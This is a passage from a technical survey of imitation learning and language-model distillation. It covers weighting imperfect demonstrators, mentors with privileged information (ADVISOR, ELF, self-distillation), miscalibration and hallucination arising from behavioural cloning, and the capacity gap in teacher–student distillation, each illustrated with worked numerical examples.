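where |A| is the number of actions. The expertise ρ_i(s) lies between 0 and 1 and can vary with the state, because someone may be good at washing dishes but bad at vacuuming. A network represents each state as a list of the skills it calls for, and each demonstrator has a matching list of abilities. The product of the two lists, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1, gives the expertise. ILEED then looks for the policy, skills and abilities that make the recorded actions most probable.

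The weights are implicit in this calculation. Differentiating the logarithm of π_i(a|s) shows that a recorded action affects the learned policy with weight

w = ρ_i(s) π(a|s) / [ρ_i(s) π(a|s) + (1 − ρ_i(s))/|A|]

An action's weight is the estimated probability that the demonstrator was following the good policy when taking it. With four actions, suppose the learner's current policy gives the recorded action a probability of 0.7. The weight is 0.96 if the demonstrator's expertise is 0.9, and 0.24 if it is 0.1. If the policy gives the action a probability of 0.1, the weights fall to 0.78 and 0.04. The learner's current policy thus affects how much weight it gives each demonstrator's actions, so a bad starting policy can reinforce itself. In simulated tests, Beliaev and colleagues trained ILEED 20 times from different starting points and kept the version that made the data most probable.

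ILEED can find a lone expert because demonstrators who act at random do not agree with one another. In a grid with obstacles, one of ten demonstrators followed a trained policy 99 per cent of the time and the other nine followed it 1 per cent of the time. ILEED earned an average reward of 0.91, compared with 0.18 for behavioural cloning. The test favoured ILEED because the demonstrators' errors came from the same random process that it assumes. When all ten demonstrators were 99 per cent reliable, ILEED scored 0.94 and behavioural cloning scored 0.63, so ILEED's advantage cannot come only from telling good demonstrators from bad ones.

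Another experiment had three consecutive tasks and three demonstrators, each an expert in a different task. When the demonstrators followed the trained policy only 1 per cent of the time outside their own task, ILEED combined their strengths and scored 0.70, compared with 0.44 for the best demonstrator. When they followed it half the time, the best demonstrator did slightly better than ILEED, at 0.90 to 0.86. This was the only experiment in which expertise varied with the state. In the others, allowing for such variation did not help.

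The results with human demonstrators were closer. Six people, two of them skilled, two average and two poor, each operated a robot arm 50 times to put a square nut on a rod. ILEED and a version of behavioural cloning with memory both succeeded 78 per cent of the time when they learned from all six people. When they learned from only the two skilled operators, ILEED succeeded 73 per cent of the time and cloning 66 per cent. Both methods gained from the weaker operators' data, even though cloning weighted all the demonstrations equally.

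ILEED is less reliable when mistakes are consistent. Suppose three demonstrators always go east from a cell and a fourth always goes south. The best fit is a policy that always goes east, with an expertise of 1 for the three and 0 for the fourth. This fit gives each set of four moves, one from each demonstrator, a probability of 1/4, compared with 1/64 if the fourth is the expert. If south is the right move, ILEED models the only competent mentor as acting at random.

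The model can also be ambiguous when all the demonstrators behave the same way. If they all go east 70 per cent of the time and in each of the other three directions 10 per cent of the time, they may be following a varied policy perfectly, or they may have an expertise of 0.6 and be trying to go east every time. Beliaev and colleagues prove that the right policy can be recovered if the skills needed in different states overlap in suitable ways, but the proof assumes that the learner already knows those skills.

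Another method, WGAIL, does not even need to know who made each demonstration. According to *Imitation Learning from Purified Demonstrations* (2023), it calculates weights from the discriminator and the learner's current policy:

w(s, a) = [(1/D(s, a) − 1) π_θ(a|s)]^(1/(k+1))

where k is a constant. Suppose D has the same meaning as in Wu and colleagues' method, the discriminator is perfect, and the learner visits each state as often as the weighted demonstrations do. The expression in square brackets is then the share of the weighted demonstrations that choose a in state s. WGAIL would therefore favour common actions, whether or not they were good ones.

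### Combining competence with feasibility

CAIL assumes that the learner's actions have the same effects as the mentor's. When they don't, even a perfect estimate of competence can give the most weight to a mentor the learner cannot follow. *Learning Feasibility to Imitate Demonstrators with Different Dynamics* replaces the yes-or-no feasibility test with a graded score. The learner first practises following each demonstration as closely as its body allows. If s_t is its state at step t and s_t^d is the mentor's, the feasibility of demonstration ξ is

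F(ξ) = exp[(−Σ_t γ_f^t d(s_t, s_t^d) − C)/σ]

where d is a distance and γ_f is a discount factor that reduces the effect of later errors. The designer chooses σ, which sets how quickly the score falls. The constant C is normally the highest value of −Σ_t γ_f^t d(s_t, s_t^d) for any demonstration, so the easiest one always scores 1, even if the learner follows it badly. Training then draws on demonstrations in proportion to their scores.

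One experiment used 48 demonstrations of a robot arm putting a book on a shelf. The arm had seven degrees of freedom in 43 demonstrations and three, like the learner, in the other five. Over 100 trials, the learner succeeded significantly more often than one that used Cao and Sadigh's earlier feasibility score. In a simulated swimming task, the advantage over that score was not significant (p = 0.12). The practice took less than 1 per cent as many steps as the main training in the simulated locomotion tasks, but a fifth as many for the robot arm.

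This score does not measure competence. Cao and Sadigh's earlier work used both feasibility and competence, but Zhang and colleagues point out that it needed the true reward of each demonstration. Multiplying a feasibility score by a competence score is a simple way to follow Cao and Sadigh's rule that neither should be low.

An example on an open part of the grid shows what the product does. The goal is three cells east. An excellent mentor steps east three times, so with γ at 0.9 its route is worth 0.9³, or 0.729. A mediocre mentor has the same skewed moves as the learner and takes eight steps, two more than necessary, so its route is worth 0.9⁸, or 0.430. The learner can copy the mediocre mentor exactly. Its closest match to the excellent mentor's route is north-east, south and north-east, which leaves it 1, 1 and 1.41 cells away after the first, second and third steps. With no discounting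 and σ set to 1, the feasibility scores are exp(−3.41), or 0.033, for the excellent mentor and 1 for the mediocre one.

| Mentor | Competence | Feasibility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent, different moves | 0.729 | 0.033 | 0.024 |
| Mediocre, same moves | 0.430 | 1 | 0.430 |

The mediocre mentor gets 18 times as much weight, but the excellent mentor would get more weight if σ were above about 6.5.

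Copying the mediocre mentor is safe, but the learner could do better. It can pass through every cell on the excellent mentor's route by alternating north-east and south, reaching the goal in six moves for a value of 0.531. The score doesn't reflect this because it compares the two agents at the same moment, which penalises the learner for being slower. A bridge, or a comparison that allowed the learner extra time, would preserve the useful part of the excellent mentor's example.

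### Letting rewards correct the mentor

A learner that receives rewards can treat demonstrations as suggestions and test whether they work. Taylor, Suay and Chernova (2011), in *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Human Demonstrations of Varying Ability*, trained a classifier to predict what a human demonstrator would do and used it to guide early reinforcement learning. In one version, the learner takes the predicted action with a probability that falls over time. If that probability starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.99 after each attempt, it is about 0.37 after 100 attempts and below 0.01 after 500. A poor demonstrator may therefore slow the learner down, but need not limit what it eventually achieves.

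Wang and Taylor (2017), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning with Confidence-Based Demonstrations*, added an estimate of the classifier's confidence in each state, so that the learner follows only high-confidence suggestions. This confidence is statistical and does not measure the mentor's competence. If a driver always brakes at green lights, the classifier will be very confident that braking comes next, and the learner has to find out from the rewards that braking is wrong.

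DIIQN, the deep version of implicit imitation, also relies on rewards, and it adjusts the mentor's influence throughout training. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis introduced its core with colleagues in 2023 and revised it in 2025. They present it as a way to surpass poor mentors without the rankings or hand-made scores that some earlier methods need. They describe CAIL as needing no labels either, but CAIL's experiments used a ranking of at least two demonstrations. Instead of such labels, DIIQN needs a reward signal and the freedom to practise, which makes it unsuitable for many of the tasks that the earlier methods address.

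### Whether a weak learner can rank its mentors

A learner that is worse than all its mentors cannot rank them by comparing their actions with its own choices. Each weighting method therefore relies on some other signal or assumption, which can lead it to overrate a particular kind of mentor.

| Source of the weights | What the learner relies on | Mentor it may overrate |
|---|---|---|
| Scored steps | A judge's opinion of some steps | One who impresses the judge |
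| CAIL | A ranking of a few attempts | One who resembles the top-ranked attempts in irrelevant ways |
| ILEED | Demonstrators' identities, and the assumption that errors are random | One of several who share a mistake |
| Feasibility score | The learner's own practice | One who is easy to copy |
| Reinforcement learning | The rewards for the task | One whose methods pay off early but limit later progress |

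One of Beliaev and colleagues' experiments comes close to a direct test. They trained ILEED on chess endings with only kings and pawns, without giving it the rules or the results. They divided the players, who had ratings between about 1,000 and 2,000, into five groups by rating. They did not expect ILEED to learn to play well, but it put the groups in the right order, with average expertise of 0.9207, 0.9274, 0.9298, 0.9328 and 0.9329. A random order would be right one time in 120.

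The learner could therefore recognise better play without being a good player. But the gap between the two strongest groups was only 0.0001, compared with 0.0067 between the two weakest, and the paper gives no margin of error for these figures. ILEED may have been able to tell weak players from average ones but not good players from better ones, and a learner needs that second distinction when all its mentors are strong.

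Rewards do not fully solve this problem, because they depend on what the learner can do after copying a move. A strong chess player might give up a queen to force checkmate five moves later. A weak learner that copied the sacrifice but missed the follow-up would lose and lower its estimate of the move. That estimate would be right for the learner's current ability, but it could stop the learner from trying the move again after becoming good enough to finish the attack.

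## When the mentor knows or sees more than the learner

A strong chess player's sacrifice is a misleading example for a weak learner who cannot finish the attack. A mentor can also mislead an equally skilful learner by acting on information that the learner doesn't have.

Suppose a learner faces two closed doors, each equally likely to be the good one. Opening the good door scores 1 and opening the bad one scores −1. Switching on a lamp lowers the score by 0.1 and reveals which door is good. A mentor who already knows never uses the lamp, opens the good door and scores 1. The learner sees the same two closed doors every time, and its record of the mentor shows "left" half the time and "right" the other half. A learner that clones the mentor's behavior therefore guesses and scores 0 on average, while one that used the lamp would score 0.9.

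*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) uses the term *imitation gap* for both the difference between the mentor's policy and the one that imitation produces, and the resulting loss. In this example, the clone earns 1 less than the mentor. Even the best learner would earn 0.1 less, because using the lamp reduces its reward by that amount. The clone loses the other 0.9 because it copies the mentor.

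### Averaging over what the learner cannot see

Let s be the full situation and o the part of it that the learner sees. If π_m is the mentor's policy, behavioural cloning's average loss over all the situations that look like o is lowest at

π(a|o) = E[π_m(a|s) | o]

The clone's policy is the mentor's policy averaged over everything hidden from the learner. Weihs and colleagues prove this for a learner that can represent any policy based on what it sees. In the two-door example, the average is one half for each door, so the loss can't fall below ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, even with more demonstrations or a larger network. More demonstrations only make the estimate of one half more precise.

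Averaging the mentor's actions can hurt the learner even when there is no information to gather. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (Li, Xie and Lu, 2025) describes a choice between two doors where only the mentor can see which is correct. The reward is 2 for correctly choosing the left door, 1 for correctly choosing the right door, and 0 for a wrong choice. Each door is correct half the time, so a learner that copies how often the mentor opens each door earns 0.75 on average, while always going left would earn 1. The mentor's actions show which door was better each time but not by how much, which the learner needs to know to make the best blind choice.

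A standard remedy for cloning's compounding errors is *DAgger*, a 2011 method in which the learner acts and the mentor labels each state the learner reaches with the action the mentor would take there. In the lamp example, if the learner happens to switch on the lamp, it can learn which door to open because the mentor's labels now match something it can see. But it still has no reason to switch on the lamp, because the mentor's label for the dark room is always to open a door.

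### Imitating where the mentor is predictable

Rewards can supply that reason. Weihs and colleagues' method, ADVISOR, mixes an imitation loss with a reinforcement-learning loss and changes the mixture from state to state:

L = E[w(s) L_imitation(s) + (1 − w(s)) L_reward(s)]

w(s) = exp(−α KL(π_m(s), π_aux(o)))

The auxiliary policy π_aux is an extra output of the learner's network, trained only to imitate the mentor from what the learner sees. In the dark room, it gives each door a probability of one half, so the KL divergence of the mentor's policy from it is ln 2. The weight is then 2^−α, where α is chosen by the designer, or about 0.06 for α = 4. With the lamp on, the auxiliary policy can predict the mentor exactly, so the weight is 1. The learner therefore learns from rewards that the lamp is worth turning on, and from the mentor which door to open afterwards.

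Their main test of the idea, Poisoned Doors, is a harsher version of the two-door example. One door is safe and gives a reward of 1, but opening it takes a long code that the learner can find only by trial and error. One of the other doors gives a reward of 2 and the rest give −2, and only the mentor knows which is which. With four doors, a perfect clone of the mentor averages −0.67. Training the clone further on rewards may not help, because it must first unlearn its habit of opening the risky doors and then find the code by chance.

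The table compares ADVISOR with other training methods on this task, on a grid with lava to avoid, and on two robot tasks in realistic simulated buildings: going to given coordinates and looking for a given kind of object. The first two columns show the average reward of the best of ten randomly chosen settings, and the last two show the percentage of successful runs.

| Method | Poisoned Doors | Lava grid | Go to coordinates | Find an object |
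|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 0 | 0 | 79.0 | 31.6 |
| Imitation only | −0.59 | 0.88 | 76.7 | 13.6 |
| Both, without adaptive weights | −0.17 | 0.94 | 78.2 | 19.8 |
| ADVISOR | 1 | 0.96 | 88.2 | 29.9 |

Only ADVISOR learned the code. In the object search, plain reinforcement learning finished slightly ahead of ADVISOR, although ADVISOR had led by 22.7 to 11.1 per cent after a tenth of the training. The last two columns also fit the theory of the gap, since imitation alone does almost as well as rewards alone when the robot knows where to go, but less than half as well when it has to search.

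In another experiment, Weihs and colleagues varied how far the mentor and the learner could see on a grid with a hidden goal. Learners that cloned the mentor performed close to the best possible when both could see equally far, and much worse when the mentor could see even slightly further. But the largest differences in sight did not always produce the worst performance.

ADVISOR's weight depends on how predictable the mentor is, which is an imperfect guide to whether the learner should copy it. Suppose the lamp is at the start of a corridor that leads to the two doors, and the mentor walks past it every time, whichever door is good. The auxiliary policy predicts this perfectly, so the weight is 1 and the rewards don't affect whether the learner stops at the lamp. The weight can also be too low, as when a mentor picks at random between two equally good routes. It stays high if the mentor's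 probabilities are available, because the auxiliary policy can match them. But if the record contains only the action taken each time, this harmless variation lowers the weight just as hidden knowledge would.

A learner that turns to rewards also loses whatever else the mentor could have taught it. Li and colleagues tested ADVISOR on a simulated four-legged robot. ADVISOR used the mentor well when the robot had full information, but when they removed the robot's velocity readings and added noise to the remaining readings, it did no better than *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), the ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm it falls back on. Their own method trains the mentor to act in ways the learner can imitate.

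### Mentors that no learner can match

*Impossibly Good Experts and How to Follow Them* (Walsman, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls a mentor impossibly good if its extra information lets it get more reward than any policy could without that information. The paper gives conditions that such a mentor must meet for a learner to find its own best policy from the mentor's advice alone. The mentor in the two-door example cannot meet any such conditions, because it would give the same advice if there were no lamp.

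In *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove that distillation can fail if the mentor acts very differently in situations that the learner cannot tell apart. They also give a condition under which distillation works. Part of the condition is that the learner can tell which state it is in from its first observation. The dark room does not meet this condition, because the learner has to act to find out which state it is in.

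For mentors that don't meet their conditions, Walsman and colleagues propose ELF Distillation, short for "Explorer Learning from Follower". Li and colleagues describe it as a form of *reward shaping*, which pays the learner a bonus for moving to more promising states. A standard bonus for moving from s to s′ is

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ is an estimate of how promising a state is. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that bonuses of this form leave the best policy unchanged, because they cancel out over a whole run.

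Whether shaping helps at the doors depends on the choice of Φ. Let Φ be the value of a follower that imitates the mentor as well as it can. This value is 0 in the dark, where the follower guesses, and 1 once the lamp is on. With γ at 1, an explorer that switches on the lamp gets a bonus of 1 immediately, well above the penalty of 0.1. If Φ were the mentor's own value, there would be no bonus, because the mentor already knows the right door and its value is 1 with or without the lamp.

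Walsman and colleagues report that ELF beat several strong alternatives on small grid tasks and in environments based on the game *Doom*. Li and colleagues, who developed a rival method, had less success with ELF in simulated locomotion. In their tests, all the methods that relied on a mentor trained beforehand, including ELF, did well on only two of the simulated bodies, and their results worsened quickly as the learner's observations got noisier.

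### When to distil and when to use rewards

In many tasks the learner's observations almost reveal what the mentor knows. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, studied this case with a model in which each observation identifies the hidden state with probability 1 − δ and may otherwise be anything. They found that whether the learner should copy the mentor depends largely on how randomly the hidden state changes.

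If it changes in a fixed way, each observation adds evidence about the same few facts, and the learner soon knows almost as much as the mentor. For a learner that remembers its last L observations, a method similar to DAgger falls short of the mentor by at most

O(δ) + 2H√S (8δ)^(L/2)

where H is the number of steps, S is the number of states, and the total reward lies between 0 and 1. The first term covers the early steps, when the learner has seen little. The second shrinks as its memory grows, provided that δ is below one eighth.

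If the state changes at random at every step, old observations don't help the learner identify the current one. Song and colleagues construct a case in which the learner's behaviour differs from the mentor's by an amount proportional to δH, up to a ceiling, however much the learner remembers. For instance, if each state requires a different action, a learner that misreads 2 per cent of states has only a 36 per cent chance of matching the mentor for 50 steps in a row. Reinforcement learning doesn't have to match the mentor, so it can look for the action with the highest expected reward given an unreliable reading. That may be a cautious action that a fully informed mentor would never take.

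They tested this on simulated bodies that had to run or walk. Without added randomness, DAgger gave the best results for all three bodies and converged faster than reinforcement learning, even counting the time needed to train the mentor. Behavioural cloning kept up only on the easiest task. When Song and colleagues added noise to the motor commands of a humanoid and a dog, reinforcement learning gained on DAgger and overtook it at the higher noise levels. Letting the learner see more past observations did not help DAgger but sometimes helped reinforcement learning, at the price of longer training. (A mentor trained with extra noise was sometimes easier to copy, which is one way to adapt a mentor to its learner.)

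The theory accounts for only part of these results. Song and colleagues estimated how well a short memory could substitute for a long one, which should predict where reinforcement learning does well. The dog task had the worst score, yet reinforcement learning came closest to the optimum on that task.

### Teachers with the answer in front of them

Developers of language models now deliberately create better-informed mentors. *Overview of self-distillation and privileged information distillation*, which covers work from 2026, explains that reinforcement learning has no successes to build on if a model never succeeds at a task. The same model may succeed if its prompt contains extra material, such as the right answer or a record of a successful attempt. In *on-policy self-distillation*, one model serves as both student and teacher. The student sees only the problem and writes its own attempt,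 while the teacher also sees the extra material and supplies target probabilities for each *token*, or piece of text, in that attempt.

*Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) gives this loss for each position in the student's attempt:

Σ_a min(q(a) log(q(a)/p(a)), 0.05)

Here q(a) and p(a) are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for token a. Without the cap of 0.05, this is the KL divergence that cloning minimises, and it leads to the same averaging. The cap limits how much any one token can add to the total. As printed, it also stops a token from directly influencing the student's updates once the cap applies. If the teacher is certain of a token, this happens whenever the student gives it a probability below about 95 per cent, so the student isn't trained on some of the hint's strongest effects.

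*Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) describes a version that keeps the task's own reward and subtracts a penalty for departing from the teacher:

R − β KL(student, teacher)

In the two-door example, how often the student uses the lamp depends heavily on β. Suppose the teacher, told which door is good, opens it with probability 0.98 and gives 0.01 each to the other door and the lamp. A student that only minimised the penalty, averaged over both cases, would use the lamp 5 per cent of the time. If the reward also counts, with the lamp worth 0.9 and a guess worth 0, the student uses the lamp 11 per cent of the time when β is 1 and 99.8 per cent when β is 0.1. The student can therefore learn to look for information that its teacher never needs, but only if β is small enough for the reward to outweigh the penalty for departing from the teacher.

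Unlike the position of a prize, the solution to a mathematics problem follows from the problem itself. A capable enough student could work it out, so the gap may close as the student improves. The hint can still do harm, though. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) cites a finding by Zhu and colleagues that hints specific to one problem may not carry over to a student that has to work without them. It also cites Kaur and colleagues, who found that such training can suppress checking and self-correction in models that reason before they answer. We would expect this from the lamp example, since a teacher that already has the solution has little reason to check its work.

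Some evidence also supports the approach. In *Better Than Your Teacher*, Choudhury and Sodhi (2025) let AI teachers see information that their students would not have when tested, and used the teachers' feedback to improve the students over several rounds. Even weak teachers could give precise guidance, and the students' test performance improved significantly, although they lacked the extra information. But Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues, in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, consider it unclear when this kind of training helps and when it harms, and what a model should see when it acts as its own teacher.

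### Mistaking a guess for knowledge

A clone that guesses may later treat its own guess as evidence. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega et al., 2021) calls this a delusion. It can affect any model that chooses actions by predicting what the mentor would do next from a history that includes the model's own actions.

Suppose the agent opens doors repeatedly. The good door now pays out 80 per cent of the time and the bad one 20 per cent, and the informed mentor opens the good door 99 per cent of the time. In the mentor's records, an opened left door is strong evidence that left is good. The model starts by opening the left door at random, and it doesn't pay out. If the model treats its choice as the mentor's, the probability that left is good is

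(0.99 × 0.2) / (0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.8) = 0.96

The model chose the left door at random, so the failure to pay out is the only evidence, and the correct probability that the left door is good is 0.2. A model that predicts the mentor's actions from the full record will most likely open the left door again. After a second failure, it will act as if the left door were good with probability 0.998, because it gives each repetition of its own guess more weight than another failure.

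To prevent the delusion, Ortega and colleagues treat each action the model has produced as an *intervention*. In causal reasoning, an intervention sets a variable from outside, so the variable's value gives no evidence about its usual causes. The model then learns about the task only from the effects of its actions. It has to be taught this distinction in training, but ordinary records of a mentor do not contain it. Ortega and colleagues therefore use a *counterfactual* teaching signal, which shows what the mentor would have done in the learner's place. DAgger's labels are an example of such a signal. In the example, the mentor would label the state after the first failure "right" about 80 per cent of the time, since the model's guess is unrelated to which door is good. This corrects the delusion but does not make the model look for a lamp.

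The delusion can arise only when a hidden factor influences both the mentor's actions and what the agent observes. Ortega and colleagues note that without such a factor, the model can safely condition on its own actions, and that the delusion may do little harm in many practical tasks. Song and colleagues mention a related "latching effect" in cloning, which arises when the learner takes the mentor's past actions as input. They gave their learners only past observations, a common practice that removes the most direct cause of the error.

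### Learning to assert without knowing

When a language model copies human text, the missing information is often whatever the writer knew. leogao, a contributor to the AI Alignment Forum, described the consequence in the post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. Let h be the information that the human has and the model lacks. The model's probability for a piece of text x is

P(x) = Σ_h P(x|h) P(h)

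Drawing text from P(x) is equivalent to guessing a value of h and then writing as though it were known. A person who knows a fact states it plainly, so the model learns to state its guesses just as plainly, with nothing to mark them as guesses. It also asks questions only as often as the better-informed human did, which is not often enough.

The post extends the argument to differences in ability. Suppose a person who is good at mental arithmetic rarely makes the small effort of using a calculator. A model that is bad at arithmetic but copies this person will use the calculator too rarely, even though both see the same problem. If the model knows more than the person, it makes the opposite error and asks for information it doesn't need. leogao considers this less dangerous, though it could lead people to underestimate the model.

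leogao attributed hallucinations in GPT-2 and GPT-3 to this mechanism, but the post contains no experiment. Gekhman and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, ran a controlled test of a closely related idea. They trained language models further on questions and answers, without reference material, and varied the share of answers that were new to the model. The models learned the new facts much more slowly than those consistent with what they already knew. As they did learn them, their tendency to give false answers rose in a straight line. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that models get most of their factual knowledge from their original training, and that later training mainly teaches them to use it.

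This fits the idea that training on answers a model cannot derive teaches it to assert without knowing, but other work suggests more than one possible cause. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews two further findings. Kang and colleagues found that a model's response to a question it cannot answer resembles the responses it learned for unfamiliar questions in training. That supports the idea of a learned habit, and suggests that a model trained to answer unfamiliar questions with "I don't know" would do so more widely. Sun and colleagues found that newly learned answers became more probable even in unrelated contexts, so some false answers may come from particular new facts appearing where they don't belong rather than from a general habit of bluffing. The paper also notes that earlier studies mostly used questions without reference material and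 mixed different kinds of knowledge, which makes the causes hard to separate.

Both explanations are reasons to match the training data to what the model already knows. *Gradual Learning* (2024) cites research in which training on facts that a model could probably already answer gave better test accuracy and less overfitting than training on all the data. However, a model trained this way learns less that is new. Each model's knowledge must also be checked separately, since the same answer may be familiar to a large model and new to a small one.

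leogao expects reinforcement learning to help, because an overconfident model earns less reward. But the usual safeguard against exploiting flaws in the reward, a KL penalty for moving away from the original clone, resists better calibration as much as any other change. The benefit also depends on how the reward treats an admission of ignorance. If a right answer scores 1, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, a model that is only 10 per cent sure still gains by asserting its guess. If a wrong answer scores −1, as the wrong door does, it gains only when it is more than 50 per cent sure.

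## Training a weaker language model on a stronger one

A student can fail to copy its teacher even when both have the same information, because it may be too weak to carry out the teacher's reasoning. Developers often face this problem in distillation, which they use because small models are cheaper to run.

The developer must decide which model to use as the teacher, whether to train the student on the teacher's text or its probabilities, which model writes the training text, and how much weight to give each token. Using the most capable model available as the teacher sometimes produces a worse student than using a weaker one.

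### Teacher text, teacher probabilities and student text

Let T(a) and S(a) be the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token a, after the same prompt and the same text so far. In the simplest method, the teacher writes a solution y and the student trains on it as ordinary text. The loss is

−Σ_t log S(y_t)

Training a weaker language model on text from a stronger one, the teacher, is behavioural cloning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes training on a fixed set of teacher text as the most common method. It works even if the developer has access only to the teacher's text.

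A developer with access to the teacher's probabilities can have the student match them. The loss at each position is the KL divergence of the teacher from the student:

Σ_a T(a) log(T(a)/S(a))

The teacher's probabilities include the alternatives that its text leaves out. Training a student on only the teacher's most probable token discards this information. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found that training students this way made them overconfident about real text, and that more training made them worse.

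Both methods leave the student exposed to cloning's compounding errors. *On-policy distillation* reduces this problem by having the student write the text and the teacher score it. The loss is

Σ_t [log S(y_t) − log T(y_t)]

where y is now the student's own text. Averaged over many samples, this is the KL divergence of the student from the teacher, the reverse of the direction used for matching. Developers usually treat log T(y_t) − log S(y_t) as a reward for each token. Suppose the student writes a token to which it gave a probability of 0.2. If the teacher gives that token 0.6, the reward is ln 3, or 1.1, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.01, the reward is −3.0.

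On-policy distillation, in which the student model trains on its own text, resembles DAgger, in which the mentor labels the states that the learner reaches. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) tested it on school maths problems with two models of the same size and design. The teacher, which had trained on such problems, scored 20.5 per cent, and the student, which had not, scored 14.4 per cent. The distilled students outscored the teacher, and those that trained on their own text did best. Training on its own text can therefore help a student even when the teacher is the same size. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 all use the method.

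### Small students and long solutions

Li, Yue and colleagues (*Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, 2025) studied how the best training text depends on the student's size. They trained ten students, with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, on teachers' solutions to the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a standard mathematics dataset.

One comparison used two 32-billion-parameter teachers. QwQ-32B-Preview wrote long solutions that tried several approaches and checked the results, while Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote short ones. Other comparisons used a large and a small teacher from the same family. The researchers kept only problems that both teachers in a pair had solved, so wrong answers from one teacher cannot explain the results.

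They measured each student's performance P by its average score on five mathematics tests, and defined two gaps:

Δ_long = P_long − P_short

Δ_large = P_large − P_small

A negative gap means the student did better with the shorter solutions or the smaller teacher. Small students tend to do better this way, which the paper calls the *small model learnability gap*. The table shows the gaps in percentage points.

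| Student | Long minus short | Qwen teachers, 72B minus 3B | Llama teachers, 70B minus 8B | Gemma teachers, 27B minus 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | −4.7 | −3.5 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Llama 1B | −3.7 | −1.9 | −0.6 | −1.8 |
| Qwen 1.5B | −7.1 | −0.8 | 1.1 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 3B | −3.1 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3B | −0.6 | 1.6 | 2.7 | −0.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 1.7 | 6.6 | 6.8 | 1.4 |
| Llama 8B | 3.7 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
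| Qwen 14B | 4.9 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 13.7 | 6.5 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Llama 70B | 3.8 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 3.4 |

The evidence that small students learn less from long solutions than from short ones is fairly convincing. All five students with up to 3 billion parameters did better with short solutions, while all five larger students did better with long ones. The 1.5-billion-parameter student lost 10.7 points on the MATH test and 7.9 on GSM8K, a set of easier problems.

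The evidence against large teachers is weaker. According to the paper's summary, students with up to 3 billion parameters do not consistently benefit from them, but both 3-billion-parameter students did slightly better with the larger Qwen teacher than with the smaller one. The three smallest students did worse with the larger teacher in eight of nine comparisons, but in five of those the difference was less than a point. Two of the five tests are also very short, so one extra correct answer raises the five-test average by 0.67 points on AIME, a competition paper with 30 problems, and by 0.5 points on AMC, which has 40. Five AMC problems account for 2.5 of the 3.5 points that the smallest student lost with the 72-billion-parameter teacher.

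The gap depended on the student's training as well as its size. A 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics had a much smaller gap for long solutions than a general model of the same size. Models without instruction training generally had larger gaps than those with it. Li, Yue and colleagues suggest that small models may lack the background knowledge to follow a strong teacher's solutions.

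Their remedy, *Mix Distillation*, trains the student on one part hard material to four parts easy. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen student averaged 40.3 after training on long solutions, 43.4 on short ones and 45.9 on the mixture. Training it on a mixture of solutions from a large and a small teacher gave 45.8, compared with 39.7 and 39.4 for the teachers separately. The gains for the 3-billion-parameter Llama student were about two points. The researchers chose the proportions by comparing scores on the same five tests, so these results are probably slightly too favourable.

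The student trained on a mixture of long and short solutions still tried alternative approaches, but it was also better at finishing its answers. In one example, the student trained on long solutions kept repeating itself and never stopped. Answers averaged 3,385 tokens after training on long solutions, 1,249 after training on the mixture, and 576 after training on short solutions.

### The capacity gap

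Long solutions differ from short ones in style as well as difficulty. Busbridge and colleagues removed most of the difference in style by giving students and teachers the same basic design and training them on the same kind of web text. The models had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, and the students were trained to match the teachers' probabilities.

They measured each model's *cross-entropy*, the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the actual next token in real text. A lower figure is better. They fitted this formula to 697 runs:

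L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T/(d₁L̃_S))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

L_S is the student's cross-entropy, L_T is the teacher's, and L̃_S is the cross-entropy the student would have reached by training directly on the same amount of real text. N is the student's number of parameters, D is the number of tokens it trains on, and the other letters are fitted constants. The term added to L_T is the student's shortfall from the teacher. This shortfall shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more text, and it grows as the teacher improves.

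The table applies the published constants to a student with 198 million parameters trained on 128 billion tokens. The teacher sizes are calculated as if each teacher trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb.

| Teacher's cross-entropy | Approximate teacher size | Student's shortfall | Student's cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 0.9 billion | 0.080 | 2.480 |
| 2.2 | 2.4 billion | 0.252 | 2.452 |
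| 2.0 | 8 billion | 0.468 | 2.468 |
| 1.9 | 16 billion | 0.583 | 2.483 |

When the teacher's figure improves by 0.2, from 2.4 to 2.2, the shortfall grows by only 0.172, so the student improves too. Another 0.2 improvement, from 2.2 to 2.0, increases the shortfall by 0.216, and the student gets worse. This reversal is the *capacity gap*. Without any teacher the student would reach 2.484, which is only slightly worse than its result with the strongest teacher in the table.

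The best and worst students in the table are only 0.031 apart, and the formula's predictions are typically accurate to within about 1 per cent, or 0.025. The calculation therefore cannot identify the best teacher precisely, but Busbridge and colleagues also saw the reversal in the measured results.

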